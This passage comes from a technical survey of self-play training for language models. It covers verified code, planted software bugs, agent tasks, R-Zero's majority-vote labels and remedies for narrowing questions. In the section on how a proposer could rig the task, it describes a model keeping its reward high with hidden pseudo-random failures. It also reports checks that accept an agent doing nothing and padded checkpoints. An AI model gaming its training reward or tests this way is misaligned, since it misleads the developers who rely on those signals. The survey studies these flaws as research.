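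The specification can still be weak. Without the second condition, a program could pass by ignoring the list and returning the largest integer that Rust's number type can hold. But an accepted program always meets its specification, so it is still a sound training example, like a valid proof of a mistranslated theorem.

Verus also rejects some correct programs, because no general tool can verify all of them. The team therefore trained only on accepted solutions. A rule like DeepSeek's, which makes failed attempts less likely, would have penalised some correct programs.

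The loop starts with 274 specifications translated from human-written problems. The solver, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, makes ten attempts at each and trains on the verified solutions. The proposer, whose weights don't change, then receives 12 specifications labelled from easy to impossible according to the solver's latest results, and writes new ones at a requested difficulty. Verus discards malformed specifications, which leaves 47.7% of the distinct ones.

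On two benchmarks it had not trained on, the model solved 25.3% and 16.2% of problems on the first attempt. Expert iteration on the original 274 specifications alone scored 11.0% on both. When the team kept the invented problems but trained on all solutions, verified or not, the score on the first benchmark fell to 11.3%, so almost all of the gain there depended on the verifier. Removing the difficulty labels had a much smaller effect, lowering scores by 2.4 points on average. Problems intended to be easy had an average solve rate of 0.55, compared with 0.36 for those intended to be hard.

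### Planting bugs in real projects

Most software has no formal specification, but much of it has tests. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta used these tests in a system called Self-play SWE-RL. In this system, one model plants bugs in real projects and also learns to repair them.

As proposer, the model receives a project's code and history, with the necessary software installed but no instructions for running the tests. It must work out how to run them, then write one set of changes that breaks the code and another that removes or weakens the tests that would detect the damage. As solver, it receives the broken code and a description of the missing tests, and must make all the tests pass. The original code passes them, so every task has at least one solution.

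A proposed bug must satisfy several conditions:

- The chosen tests pass on the original code, and a minimum number of them fail once the bug is in place.
- Weakening the tests hides at least some of the failures.
- Restoring any one of the changed files makes at least one failing test pass, so every changed file contributes to the bug.

The system restores the original test files before grading a repair, so the solver can't pass by editing them. It also deletes the project's history before the solver starts, because the history contains the correct code.

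If $\hat p$ is the share of repair attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the bug fails the checks} \\ -0.8 & \text{if } \hat p = 0 \text{ or } \hat p = 1 \\ 1 - 1.8\,\hat p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For valid bugs, this reward is a scaled and shifted version of Absolute Zero's, so with eight attempts per bug, the average reward again peaks at a solve rate of about 0.26. Failed repairs become new tasks, so the solver practices on the kinds of mistakes it makes.

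The team started from a 32-billion-parameter Meta model that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. Self-play raised its score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-bench Pro. Throughout training, it scored higher than a baseline that used the same projects with human-written issue descriptions and tests. This is impressive because both benchmarks describe their problems in ordinary language, which the self-play tasks never did. The runs lasted only 150 training steps, so they give little evidence of how far the method can go.

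The proposer's instructions affected the results. When the team simply asked for a bug, the model tended to make one-line edits, such as changing a 0 to a 1. It produced more useful bugs when told to delete large pieces of code or undo past changes. Rewarding the proposer for any valid bug worked almost as well as including the solve rate in its reward. Similarly, training the proposer added little to the Absolute Zero Reasoner's scores.

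An independent test found a much smaller gain. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built their own version of the method in *SWE-growth* and applied it to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, starting from 101 human-reported issues. The model's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 27.7% to 29.1%, about as much as scores vary between evaluation runs. The result doesn't contradict Meta's, because they used a different model and far fewer starting tasks, but the size of the gain depends on the conditions.

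*Socratic-SWE* (2026) creates repair tasks from records of the agent's previous attempts. The paper argues that existing bug-generation methods mostly ignore the agent's experience in training.

### How a proposer could rig the task

Wei and colleagues also considered how a very capable proposer might get high rewards without teaching the solver anything. The proposer's reward is highest when the solver usually fails. It could, for example, add code that fails at random about three-quarters of the time, then scramble the rest of the project so thoroughly that the solver can't find the addition. The solve rate would then stay near the level that maximizes the proposer's reward, no matter how good the solver became.

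Running each test twice would expose ordinary randomness, but not a "random" number that the proposer could calculate from the text of the solver's code. Any given repair would then get the same result every time, but different repairs would still pass or fail by chance.

This argument is theoretical, and a model would probably need to understand its training setup to discover such a strategy. The team advises basing tasks on varied real code, keeping the proposer close to its original instructions, and stopping well before it finds its best strategy. AlphaZero needed no such limit because a stronger opponent in Go is better practice.

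### Checks that accept doing nothing

Many jobs for computer agents have no existing tests. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) studied agents that use software tools to browse websites, do calculations, and handle customers' orders and flight bookings. Their proposer, a fixed copy of Llama-3.1-8B, tries out the tools and then writes a task consisting of an instruction, an example solution, three examples of failure and a short program that checks the result. The system keeps a task only if the program accepts the solution and rejects all three failures.

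The check ran without errors for 47.7% of tasks. Requiring the example solution to pass as well left 9.5%, and adding the failure examples left 5.2%.

One of the researchers then reviewed 50 attempts by hand for each version of the filter. Requiring a working solution removed many impossible tasks, such as returning an order that didn't exist, but it increased the share of wrong work that passed. A lenient check is more likely to accept the example solution, so the filter tended to keep lenient checks, including some that accepted an agent that had done nothing. Adding the failure examples eliminated these errors from the sample. Many instructions were still incomplete, such as a request to return "one of my latest orders" without saying which one, so the agent could do reasonable work and still fail.

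After training on 800 of these tasks, a Llama-3.1-8B agent's average success rate rose from 12.0% to 23.5%. An earlier method, in which the same model wrote instructions from the tools' documentation and judged the results itself, reached only 12.9%. Web browsing accounted for 7.2 of the 11.5 points gained, while the success rate for flight booking rose only from 2.5% to 4.2%. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the agents mostly learned skills specific to each environment.

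### When every attempt fails

A solver can only learn from a task that it completes on some attempts and fails on others. Liang and colleagues measured how often this happened in software self-play, using groups of four repair attempts. All four attempts failed in 47 of the 63 groups and all four succeeded in three, so 79% of the groups gave the solver no signal.

An agent that gets each step of a 20-step task right with probability 0.9 completes the whole task with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. Four attempts would all fail 60% of the time. With a per-step probability of 0.8, the agent completes the task only 1.2% of the time.

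The agent can also be rewarded for each checkpoint it reaches, with one checkpoint after every fifth step. We assume for simplicity that an attempt ends at the first mistake. At 0.9 per step, the agent reaches the first checkpoint $0.9^5$, or 59%, of the time. Attempts that reach different numbers of checkpoints earn different rewards, so the training rule can compare them. The table shows how often all attempts in a group earn the same reward and so provide no signal.

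| Success per step | Whole task | 4 attempts, final check only | 4 attempts, with checkpoints | 16 attempts, final check only | 16 attempts, with checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12% | 60% | 3% | 13% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 1.2% | 95% | 21% | 83% | 0.2% |

More attempts also help, but hard tasks need so many that this takes a lot of compute. Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Explorer-Zero* that a task with a 1% solve rate needs 299 attempts to keep the chance of an uninformative group below 5%. Checkpoints take less compute, but they only help if the failures don't all happen in the same place.

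Another solution is to use a stronger model. In the experiment by Liang's team, a second Qwen model solved 17 of the 47 tasks that the first had failed to solve. Training the first model on these solutions, together with better task selection, raised its SWE-bench Pro score to 31.7%, compared with 29.1% for self-play alone. But the first model is then learning partly from answers it could not find itself.

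### Explorer-Zero: checkpoints from the proposer's own work

In Explorer-Zero, the proposer creates the checkpoints by doing the task first. It explores a simulated environment, announces a task and carries it out, saving the environment's state whenever it completes a meaningful part. The final state defines success. In one example, the proposer takes a plate from a cabinet, cools it in the fridge, saves a checkpoint and puts the plate back. Completing the task first shows that it is possible, and the system can check the solver's work by comparing the states it reaches with the saved ones.

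If there are $K$ checkpoints and the solver reaches $k$ of them, its reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final state matches} \\ k/K & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

One flaw is that a solver can reach every checkpoint, fail the task and still score 1. In the plate example, a solver that cooled the plate but never put it back would get the full score.

The proposer receives a reward of up to 1 for difficulty, which peaks when the solve rate is 0.5. It also receives 0.3 for each checkpoint and 0.3 for each kind of action it uses. Four checkpoints therefore add 1.2, more than the maximum for difficulty, which gives the proposer an incentive to add pointless ones. The system gives no reward for near-duplicates and rejects tasks that mention objects or applications the proposer never used.

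During training, the average number of checkpoints rose from about 0.8 to 2.3. A larger share of the steps contributed to the final task than with a proposer that set no checkpoints, so most of the checkpoints were probably not padding. But some were. In one published example, the proposer counted logging in to a music service as a checkpoint, even though its prompt prohibited such preparation.

The team tested Explorer-Zero on simulated housework, simulated science experiments and everyday apps. The housework and science tests used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the app results below are from a 30-billion-parameter one. The team ran all the methods itself.

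| Tasks completed | Housework | Science | Apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.1% | 7.0% | 25.2% |
| Self-Challenging method | 66.4% | 35.7% | 51.9% |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1% | 42.9% | 59.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on human-made tasks | 95.7% | 49.6% | 62.7% |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-made tasks | 98.6% | 63.3% | 69.2% |

Human-made tasks alone still worked better than self-set tasks alone, though on apps the difference was only three points. Combining the two worked best, perhaps partly because it involved more training.

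Without checkpoints, Explorer-Zero scored 45.8% on apps, almost 14 points lower. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the more detailed reward, because checkpoints also change which tasks the proposer writes. But the advantage of checkpoints was largest on the most complex tasks and small or absent on simple ones, as we would expect if they help most when success is rare.

### SPADE: writing the environment as well

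Explorer-Zero needs a simulator that people have already built, whereas in *SPADE* the proposer writes the simulator too. Each environment is a Python program with one function that starts an episode and another that takes the agent's action, updates the state and returns an observation and a reward. An environment for practising tool use contains simulated tools, a database that the tools can change, and three to five requests from a user. The agent gets its reward only if it fulfils every request.

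The system discards programs that don't run. For tool use, it also runs each success check from several starting states, and a language model judges whether the check could be passed with the tools provided.

A solve rate of zero doesn't show whether a task is impossible or just too hard for now. SPADE's proposer therefore writes a hint for each environment, and the agent plays both with and without it. The gap in average reward is

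$$r = \bar r_{\text{with hint}} - \bar r_{\text{without hint}}$$

In a game about audio settings, for example, the agent averaged 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, a gap of 0.35. The gap is near zero if the agent already wins easily or can't win even with help.

The gap can still reward a useless game, such as one in which winning depends on guessing an arbitrary secret. A hint that narrows down the possibilities will help a great deal, but the agent will learn nothing that applies elsewhere. SPADE's prompt forbids hints that reveal the exact answer, and the gap makes up only 40% of the proposer's final reward. The other 60% favours environments in which the agent wins between 40% and 60% of the time.

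Training on these games raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on eight benchmarks from 50.2 to 58.3, compared with 53.0 for reinforcement learning on an existing set of 400 hand-built environments. About four-fifths of SPADE's gain came from four groups of procedurally generated reasoning puzzles, which are fairly similar to the training games. Competition mathematics scores improved by only about a point. In the separate tool-use experiment, scores on three benchmarks rose by 3.6 to 13.9 points, with the largest gains where the test most resembled the generated environments. The team compared these scores with published results from systems that used different models and training data.

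Training on a fixed collection of games written by GPT-5.5, a stronger model, also reached only 53.0. This suggests that adapting the games to the agent mattered, although the fixed collection also lacked SPADE's memory of earlier environments. SPADE's proposer draws ideas from human-written documents. Without these documents, the average fell to 53.5 and the games became repetitive.

### What people supplied

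All five systems start from pretrained models, and each also uses something else that people made. The last column compares each system with training on human-made tasks or environments.

| System | Other human material | Result against human-made tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Wilf and colleagues | 274 translated specifications | Ahead of training on those 274 alone |
| Wei and colleagues | Real projects, with their tests and history | Ahead throughout training |
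| Zhou and colleagues | Tools, websites and customer databases | Behind |
| *SPADE* | 15,000 documents for games and 15,000 for tool use | Ahead on games by 5.3 points |
| Liu and colleagues | Three simulators | Behind on all three |

Building a simulator can take longer than writing the tasks for a short puzzle benchmark, but people only have to build it once. A proposer can then generate as many tasks as the simulator allows. Creating the data for the apps benchmark, including its human-made tasks, took five months of work.

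### The cost of an attempt

AlphaGo Zero's three-day run produced 4.9 million games. SPADE's run on games allowed at most 2,400 environments with 80 attempts at each, or 192,000 attempts. Meta used 512 Nvidia H100 chips for each standard run of Self-play SWE-RL, and 448 of them only generated attempts. Each run processed about 2.5 billion tokens. An attempt could use up to 131,072 tokens, and at that length 2.5 billion tokens would cover only about 19,000 attempts.

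Long computing times also lead researchers to make fewer attempts per task, which makes rare successes harder to detect. Meta used eight attempts, half as many as DeepSeek, to keep the waiting time acceptable. Smaller experiments are still practical. Explorer-Zero's training on apps took about 29 hours on eight H100s, and the main experiment with Verus took about 24 hours on eight cheaper chips.

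Rejecting bad tasks early can save much of this computation. In the Verus experiment, the solver's attempts would have taken 2.1 times as much computation if it had also tried the malformed specifications, which no program could satisfy.

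## Why the loops stop improving

Python, Lean and test suites can reject an answer even when the model assigns it a high probability. Most questions can't be checked this way, so a loop that trains on them needs another source of reference answers. Several systems derive these from the solver's own outputs. They show most clearly how improvement stops, because researchers have kept running them after their performance began to decline.

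### R-Zero

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, trained models on mathematics questions that the models wrote, with no outside checker. They started with two copies of one base model. One became the proposer and the other the solver, and each kept its own weights from then on. A round goes like this:

1. The proposer trains for five steps while the solver stays fixed. The solver answers each new question ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct. The proposer earns most when half the answers match that one, and loses reward when its wording overlaps with other questions in the same batch.
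2. The proposer writes 8,000 questions, and the solver again answers each one ten times. The system keeps a question if between three and seven of the answers match the most common one.
3. The solver trains for 15 steps on the questions that remain, with the majority answer as the key.

Absolute Zero's $\hat p$ was the share of answers that Python accepted. In R-Zero it is an agreement rate,

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \mathbf{1}\{y_j = \tilde y\}$$

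where $y_1,\dots,y_{10}$ are the solver's answers and $\tilde y$ is the most common of them. This equals the solve rate only when the majority is right.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, over four rounds. Google's Gemini judged a sample of the majority answers afterwards, and the loop did not use its judgments.

| | Mathematics average | Majority answers that Gemini judged correct |
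|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | – |
| Round 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% |
| Round 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% |
| Round 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% |
| Round 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% |

The first round produced 5.5 of the 6.5 points the model gained. The next two rounds together added about one point, and the fourth lost 2.6. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after one round. Larger models peaked later, but models of every size the team followed this way eventually declined.

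The early gains are real, and some carried over to other subjects. The 4B model's average on three tests of general reasoning rose from 26.3 to 31.2, although the proposer was prompted only for mathematics questions. Training the proposer mattered more here than in Absolute Zero, at least for the 4B model. With questions from an untrained proposer, the 4B model made about a third of its full gain in mathematics, and the 8B model made about two-thirds.

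Later papers confirm the decline. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, ran R-Zero for five rounds. The 4B model's score fell from 49.1 to 42.9, almost exactly where it had started. The 8B model's score fell from 54.7 to 53.1, still well above its starting score of 49.2. Yu, Mou and colleagues report a similar pattern for another method that trains models on their own labels. The 1.5B and 7B Qwen2.5-Math models gained 3.2 and 5.3 points in three rounds, but further rounds helped little or made the models worse.

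### When the majority is wrong

Suppose the solver gives the correct answer, A, 30% of the time and the same wrong answer, B, 50% of the time. The other 20% of its attempts each give a different wrong answer. In ten attempts, B gets the most votes 71% of the time and A 18%, with a tie in the remaining 11%. More attempts make this worse, and with 100, B wins about 99% of the time.

B's expected share is one half, so this kind of question earns the proposer the highest reward, and it will usually pass the filter too. The solver then trains with B as the answer key. In a group where half the answers are B, DeepSeek's training rule gives each B a weight of +1 and every other answer −1, so the correct answer, A, is penalized as much as a nonsensical one. If the update raises B from 50% to 70% and shrinks everything else in proportion, A drops from 30% to 18%. The agreement rate rises, just as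 it would if the solver had learned something, and the loop has no signal that distinguishes the two cases.

The same procedure helps if the figures for A and B are swapped. The vote then corresponds to the expert in expert iteration, and the single answer corresponds to the apprentice. A loop of this kind can improve while the vote is right more often than a single answer, but it has less left to gain as that gap closes.

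Huang and colleagues published figures from which one can work out the gap. They sampled 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and used GPT-4o's answers as the truth. (GPT-4o was more generous than Gemini and judged 79%, 69% and 63% of the majority answers correct.)

| | Solver before training on the round's questions | Solver afterwards | Majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 48.0% | 59.0% | 79% |
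| Round 2 | 53.0% | 51.5% | 69% |
| Round 3 | 45.0% | 50.5% | 63% |

The vote started 31 points ahead of a single answer, but its lead was only 16 points in the second round and 18 in the third. Differences of a few points mean little with 200 questions, but the drop after the first round is large, and most of the benchmark gains stopped then too.

The labels get worse because the proposer keeps generating questions on which the solver's answers disagree. As the solver improves, those questions are increasingly either very hard or badly posed. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, point out that disagreement doesn't show which. Their version of R-Zero trains the solver on the proposer's own stated answer instead of a vote, but its labels also got worse. The proposer's answers were correct 56–81% of the time in the first round,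 depending on the run, and about 32–39% in the last.

Sharing weights makes the labels worse still. When Huang's team used one model for both roles, the share of correct labels fell from 63.4% in the first round to 32.6% in the third. The model's score peaked at 47.3 after the first round and fell to 43.9 by the fourth. The team suspects that the model becomes overconfident because it votes on questions it wrote.

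Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause, although the evidence above points to them. They note that the 0.6B model began to decline when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model was still improving at 48.8%. But the 70.6% comes from the round in which the small model improved. In the next round, when it got worse, the figure was 53.4%. That is much closer to 48.8%, which makes the argument much weaker, and small models may simply tolerate less noise. A better reason for doubt is that the three sizes of model peaked at different times, which label accuracy alone can't explain because it was nearly the same for all three in every round.

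R-Zero guards against bad labels mainly by filtering out questions on which the solver's answers show very low agreement. Without the filter, the 4B model's general-reasoning average fell by 4.5 points and its mathematics average by 1.7. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) stops training the proposer, but its labels still come from the solver's pooled answers. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge that evolves along with the proposer and solver. Neither adds a check from outside the loop, such as Lean or Python.

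### Questions that differ only in wording

R-Zero's repetition penalty compares questions only within one batch, using BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share. A proposer can therefore avoid the penalty and still repeat itself. It can reuse questions from the last round, since nothing records them, or it can change a question's story and keep the mathematics. A puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits shares few words with one about vehicles and their wheels, but the same pair of equations solves both.

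To measure repetition, Li's team found the three questions from earlier rounds that were most similar to each new question and asked GPT-4o whether the new question was equivalent to any of them. Under R-Zero, the share of repeats rose from 71% to 84%, while the repetition penalty fell.

*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) sorted questions into 128 groups by meaning. The untrained model's questions fell into 89 groups, and R-Zero's into 65. One group held 951 questions, almost all of them variations on a template that asks for the smallest $n$ at which one polynomial divides another. The first published example asks when $x^n + x^{n-1} + \dots + x + 1$ is divisible by $x^3 + x^2 + x + 1$. The answer is 3, because the two polynomials are then identical.

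Dineen's team found that the narrowing happened almost entirely between the first and second rounds. The average agreement rate on new questions rose from 0.50 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.71 to 0.92 for the 8B model, well above the upper limit of 0.7 for training. The proposer was now producing questions that were too easy. By the fifth round, only 6.4% of the 8B proposer's questions, about 510 of 8,000, fell within the useful range. Measures based on wording stayed flat throughout, so they did not detect the narrowing.

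Some measures improve largely because the questions get longer. Yu, Liang and colleagues, whose team overlaps with R-Zero's, measured variety by counting distinct word pairs in the questions. Variety fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps and then recovered, but only because the questions had become extremely long and longer texts contain more word pairs. The questions also got harder, mostly because of their length. The long chains of "or" in Self-Guided Self-Play were a similar case.

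Questions narrow and labels get worse at the same time during the loop, so it's hard to tell which does the damage. To separate the two, Dineen and colleagues took the fifth-round questions from several 8B runs, had GPT-5-mini solve them, and kept only the 20–31% where its answer matched the recorded one. They then trained a fresh 4B model on each set. Questions from plain R-Zero raised its average score from 30.1 to 38.2, and the more varied questions from their own method raised it to 41.3. Variety therefore helps even when the labels are sound. This is the cleanest evidence that narrowing does harm of its own, though it comes from one training run per set and a three-point difference isn't huge.

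#### Three remedies

Li's remedy, R-Diverse, gives the proposer a memory. A separate coding model turns each question into a short Python program that would solve it, with names like "apples" replaced by generic variables. A second model converts the program into a vector, so that questions with the same solution method end up close together even if their wording differs. A new question then loses

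$$\tfrac12\max(0,\ s_{\max}-0.5) + \tfrac12\max(0,\ s_{\text{mean}}-0.25)$$

where $s_{\max}$ is its similarity to the closest question in memory and $s_{\text{mean}}$ its average similarity to all of them. A near-copy with $s_{\max} = 0.9$ and $s_{\text{mean}} = 0.45$ loses 0.3, when the most it can earn for difficulty is 0.5. The solver also revisits old questions, which make up 30% of its training set, so that it doesn't forget earlier skills.

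R-Diverse improved in each of five rounds. The 4B model reached 52.6, against R-Zero's peak of 49.1, and the 8B model reached 56.5, against 54.7. Removing the memory lowered the 4B model's score by 3.0 points, and going back to comparing questions by wording lowered it by 2.1.

Dineen's remedy, vocabulary dropout, is cruder. For each batch, it blocks a new random 15% or 25% of the proposer's vocabulary, except for a few tokens that the format requires. If a template the proposer often uses needs 20 particular tokens, and each has a 75% chance of being available, all 20 are available in only $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%, of batches. The proposer can use substitutes, but it can't rely on the same ones in every batch.

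After five rounds with 25% of the tokens blocked, the 8B solver scored an average of 43.8 over three runs. Plain R-Zero scored 39.4, barely above the untrained model's 38.9. The 4B model benefited much less. Blocking 15% of the tokens raised its score from 38.3 to 39.3, but blocking 25% lowered it to 36.5, probably because a small model has fewer other ways to phrase a good question. The method doesn't correct the labels, and it made the proposer's answers slightly less accurate.

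Mishra's system, Prism, rewards the proposer for visiting neglected groups. It multiplies the reward for difficulty by

$$1 + 5e^{-n_c/\bar n}$$

where $n_c$ is a running count of questions in the group and $\bar n$ is the average count. A question in an empty group earns six times the basic reward, one in an average group 2.8 times, and one in a group with five times the average count hardly more than the basic reward. Because the factor multiplies the difficulty reward, an unusual question that is far too easy or too hard still earns nothing.

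Prism's questions covered 107 of the 128 groups, but Prism trains on that measure, so an independent one would be more convincing. The evidence that it helps the solver is weaker. After four rounds, the 4B model scored 81.0% on MATH-500 and R-Zero scored 79.6%, a difference of seven questions. Changing the 5 in the formula to 3 or 8 removed most or all of that advantage. Mishra says the R-Zero scores come from a new implementation under matched conditions, but all seven scores are identical to the ones Huang and colleagues published. Prism also relies on human data, because Mishra built the groups from about 12,500 human-written problems.

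### Facts the loop does not contain

Even if the questions were varied and the answers mostly correct, both would still come from one model's weights. If the model has the wrong date for a battle, it can't correct the error in either role, and voting among a hundred of its answers will only reinforce it. Yu, Liang and colleagues attribute both drift and narrowing partly to the model's fixed knowledge, which makes its questions return to familiar topics and its biases strengthen.

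The argument applies better to facts than to reasoning. AlphaZero also learned from a closed loop, since the rules of a game already determine which moves are good and the program only had to work them out. Mathematics is similar. But AlphaZero had the exact result of every game, and each result gave it information that its network lacked. A majority vote adds much less, because it only summarises the answers the solver already tends to give.

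*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) brings in information by having the proposer take documents from a large collection and write questions about them. The answer key comes from the document instead of a vote. This addresses the problems with labels and question variety as well as the missing facts. Liu's team calls the documents a key ingredient in sustained improvement.

Yu, Liang and colleagues compared SPICE's published scores with their own runs of R-Zero on nine benchmarks. SPICE averaged 51.4 at 4B and 55.4 at 8B, while R-Zero averaged 48.2 and 53.7. If missing facts were the main problem, SPICE's documents should help more on the four broad tests, which cover subjects such as law and biology, than on the five mathematics tests. SPICE's lead was larger on the broad tests at 8B, about 2.5 points against 1.2 in mathematics, but smaller at 4B, 2.8 against 3.5. The benefit therefore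 probably comes as much from better labels and more varied questions as from new facts.

Other systems connect the loop to a live source of information. *Dr. Zero* (2026) gives its proposer and solver a search engine and states that the loop relies on it to improve. *WIST* collects its material from the open web and expands a tree of topics as it goes. Across four base models, it usually did better than both closed loops and loops with a fixed collection of documents.

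#### A small amount of human data

Yu, Liang and colleagues built R-Few, which adds human examples to R-Zero. The examples are 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a set of 232,000 questions and answers gathered from the web. Before the proposer writes each question, R-Few gives it between zero and five of these examples, chosen at random. The solver trains on both the human questions and the new ones, limited to those it solves 30–70% of the time, with extra weight on the human ones.

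| Average on nine benchmarks | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, about 2,300 human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, about 11,600 human examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, all 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

At 8B, R-Few slightly outscored a model trained on 20 times as much human data, but at 4B it remained well behind. The paper doesn't include a model trained on the 11,600 examples alone, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from steering the proposer rather than from ordinary practice on good questions. The examples did keep the proposer's questions about as long and as varied as at the start, while R-Zero's kept getting longer.

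The choice of examples also affects what the model learns. Examples from one subject usually helped most in that subject, and mathematics examples helped in the widest range of subjects. A developer could therefore steer the loop's development by choosing the examples.

Human data may work even better after the loop than inside it. Huang and colleagues found that a model trained first with R-Zero and then on labelled problems scored 2.35 points higher than one trained on the labelled problems alone. It also outscored a model trained with both from the start.

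### Tasks with no answer to match

Majority voting works only when answers can match, as when two solvers both arrive at 42. No two essays are the same, so none is the most common. Huang and colleagues list creative writing and dialogue among the tasks that R-Zero can't easily handle.

A request to write a polite refusal has no exact check, so the score usually has to come from a model's opinion. The quality of the grader therefore limits a loop that practises such requests, and a model that grades its own work can repeat the misjudgement that produced it. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, from Meta and UC Berkeley, treats ability as performance in a competitive game that a model plays against itself, and tests the idea with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on instruction-following as well as on mathematics and coding.

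In a test by Yu, Mou and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini judged 50 comparisons in which length might mislead, and without written criteria it preferred the better answer only 24% of the time. A solver that trained against it on such cases would receive the wrong signal about three times in four, and would learn to write longer answers. The two models in the test that were built specifically to score answers were among the weakest judges, even with written criteria. A weak judge causes the same problem as weak tests in software tasks, but it is harder to fix because nobody can simply add the missing test.

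Yu, Mou and colleagues surveyed self-play studies by subject and found them concentrated in areas where a program or an answer key can check the result. They connect this to the "verifier's law", the idea that AI progresses fastest on the tasks that are easiest to check. The reported stalls and remedies therefore come largely from mathematics, where conditions for self-training are relatively favourable.

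### How long the remedies last

No one has yet shown a loop of this kind that doesn't plateau. Even the longest runs with a remedy are short, and all of them used small models.

| Remedy | Model sizes | Rounds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: memory of past questions | 4B, 8B | 5 | Rose every round |
| Dineen and colleagues: blocked tokens | 4B, 8B | 5 | Ahead of R-Zero by 1.0 and 4.4 points |
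| Mishra: reward for neglected groups | 4B | 4 | Ahead of R-Zero on all seven benchmarks |
| Yu, Liang and colleagues: human examples | 4B, 8B | 10 shorter ones | Reached a plateau later than R-Zero |

In R-Diverse, the solver trains for 75 steps over five rounds. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on human-made questions with reliable answers. If a solver is still improving at step 75, that is weak evidence that it would still be improving at step 1,000.

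R-Diverse's gains were already shrinking. The 4B model gained 8.1 points in the first three rounds and 1.9 in the last two, while the 8B model gained 6.2 and then 1.1. Both results are consistent with a plateau soon after the fifth round. *MM-Zero* (2026), which applies the idea to models that read images, is a possible exception. Its 8B solver improved from 50.7% to 54.1% on visual mathematics in three rounds, and the paper reports an average of 56.6% after five with no sign of saturation, though five rounds is also a short run.

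Loops with an exact verifier have run far longer. STP lasted 48 rounds, and Self-Guided Self-Play made more than 230 passes through its problems. Lean rules out invalid proofs, so these runs had no equivalent of R-Zero's falling label accuracy. Narrowing was still a problem, and the curve fitted to Self-Guided Self-Play levels off with about a third of its problems unproved.

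## How much human data the loop still needs

Papers in this field often describe their loops as running on "zero data". The table shows which of the four kinds of human input each of the main systems uses. The system in the last row, from *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026), starts from random weights.

| System | Text | Tasks | Answers | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
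| STaR | Pretraining data | Existing question sets | Final answers and about ten sample rationales | Match with the known answer |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner | Pretraining data | One function that returns its input, plus prompts suggesting kinds of program | None | Python and a list of banned modules |
| R-Zero | Pretraining data | A prompt asking for mathematics questions | None | None (majority vote) |
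| STP | Pretraining data | LeanWorkbook, translated from human problems | Human-written proofs, for the first fine-tuning | Lean or Isabelle, and an elegance filter |
| Self-Guided Self-Play | Pretraining data | 3,323 translated problems | None inside the loop | Lean, and a rubric that researchers revised after a trial run |
| Self-play SWE-RL | Pretraining data | Real software projects | The projects' working code | The projects' tests |
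| Minimo | None | Axioms | None | The rules of proof |
| Self-play pretraining | None for training, but some web text and DNA for choosing settings | None | None | A reward formula that researchers picked after trials |

Six of the eight systems start from a pretrained model, and the pretraining text makes up almost all of their human data by volume. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's roughly 80,000 questions would total 16 million tokens if they averaged 200 tokens each, about a millionth of the 14.8 trillion tokens used to pretrain its base model. Generating the questions automatically saves people work, but it hardly changes how much human writing the model depends on.

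The amount of human data a loop uses doesn't determine how much that data matters. Lean is tiny compared with a crawl of the web, yet the loops that used it ran far longer than R-Zero did.

The pretraining text would also matter less if the loop taught the model things that pretraining had not. Researchers have argued since early 2025 about whether this happens, mostly using models trained on human-made tasks. The question matters at least as much for self-set tasks, which come from the model being trained.

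### When base models overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether reinforcement learning adds ability that the base model lacks. Several of them, including Andrew Zhao, published Absolute Zero a month later. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem from a base model and from the same model after reinforcement learning, and counted a problem as solved if any answer was correct. If training had added ability, the trained model should have kept its lead no matter how many attempts both models had.

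Instead the base models caught up and went ahead, usually somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. The team saw the same pattern in programming and in questions about images. In a run of their own with Qwen2.5-7B, the gap opened as training went on. These are the scores on 821 competition problems that the model had not trained on:

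| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

To see how the curves can cross, take a benchmark with equal numbers of easy and hard problems. The base model solves each easy problem 30% of the time and each hard one 2% of the time. Training raises the first figure to 90% and lowers the second to 0.1%. Averaging $1-(1-p)^k$ over the two kinds of problem gives:

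| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
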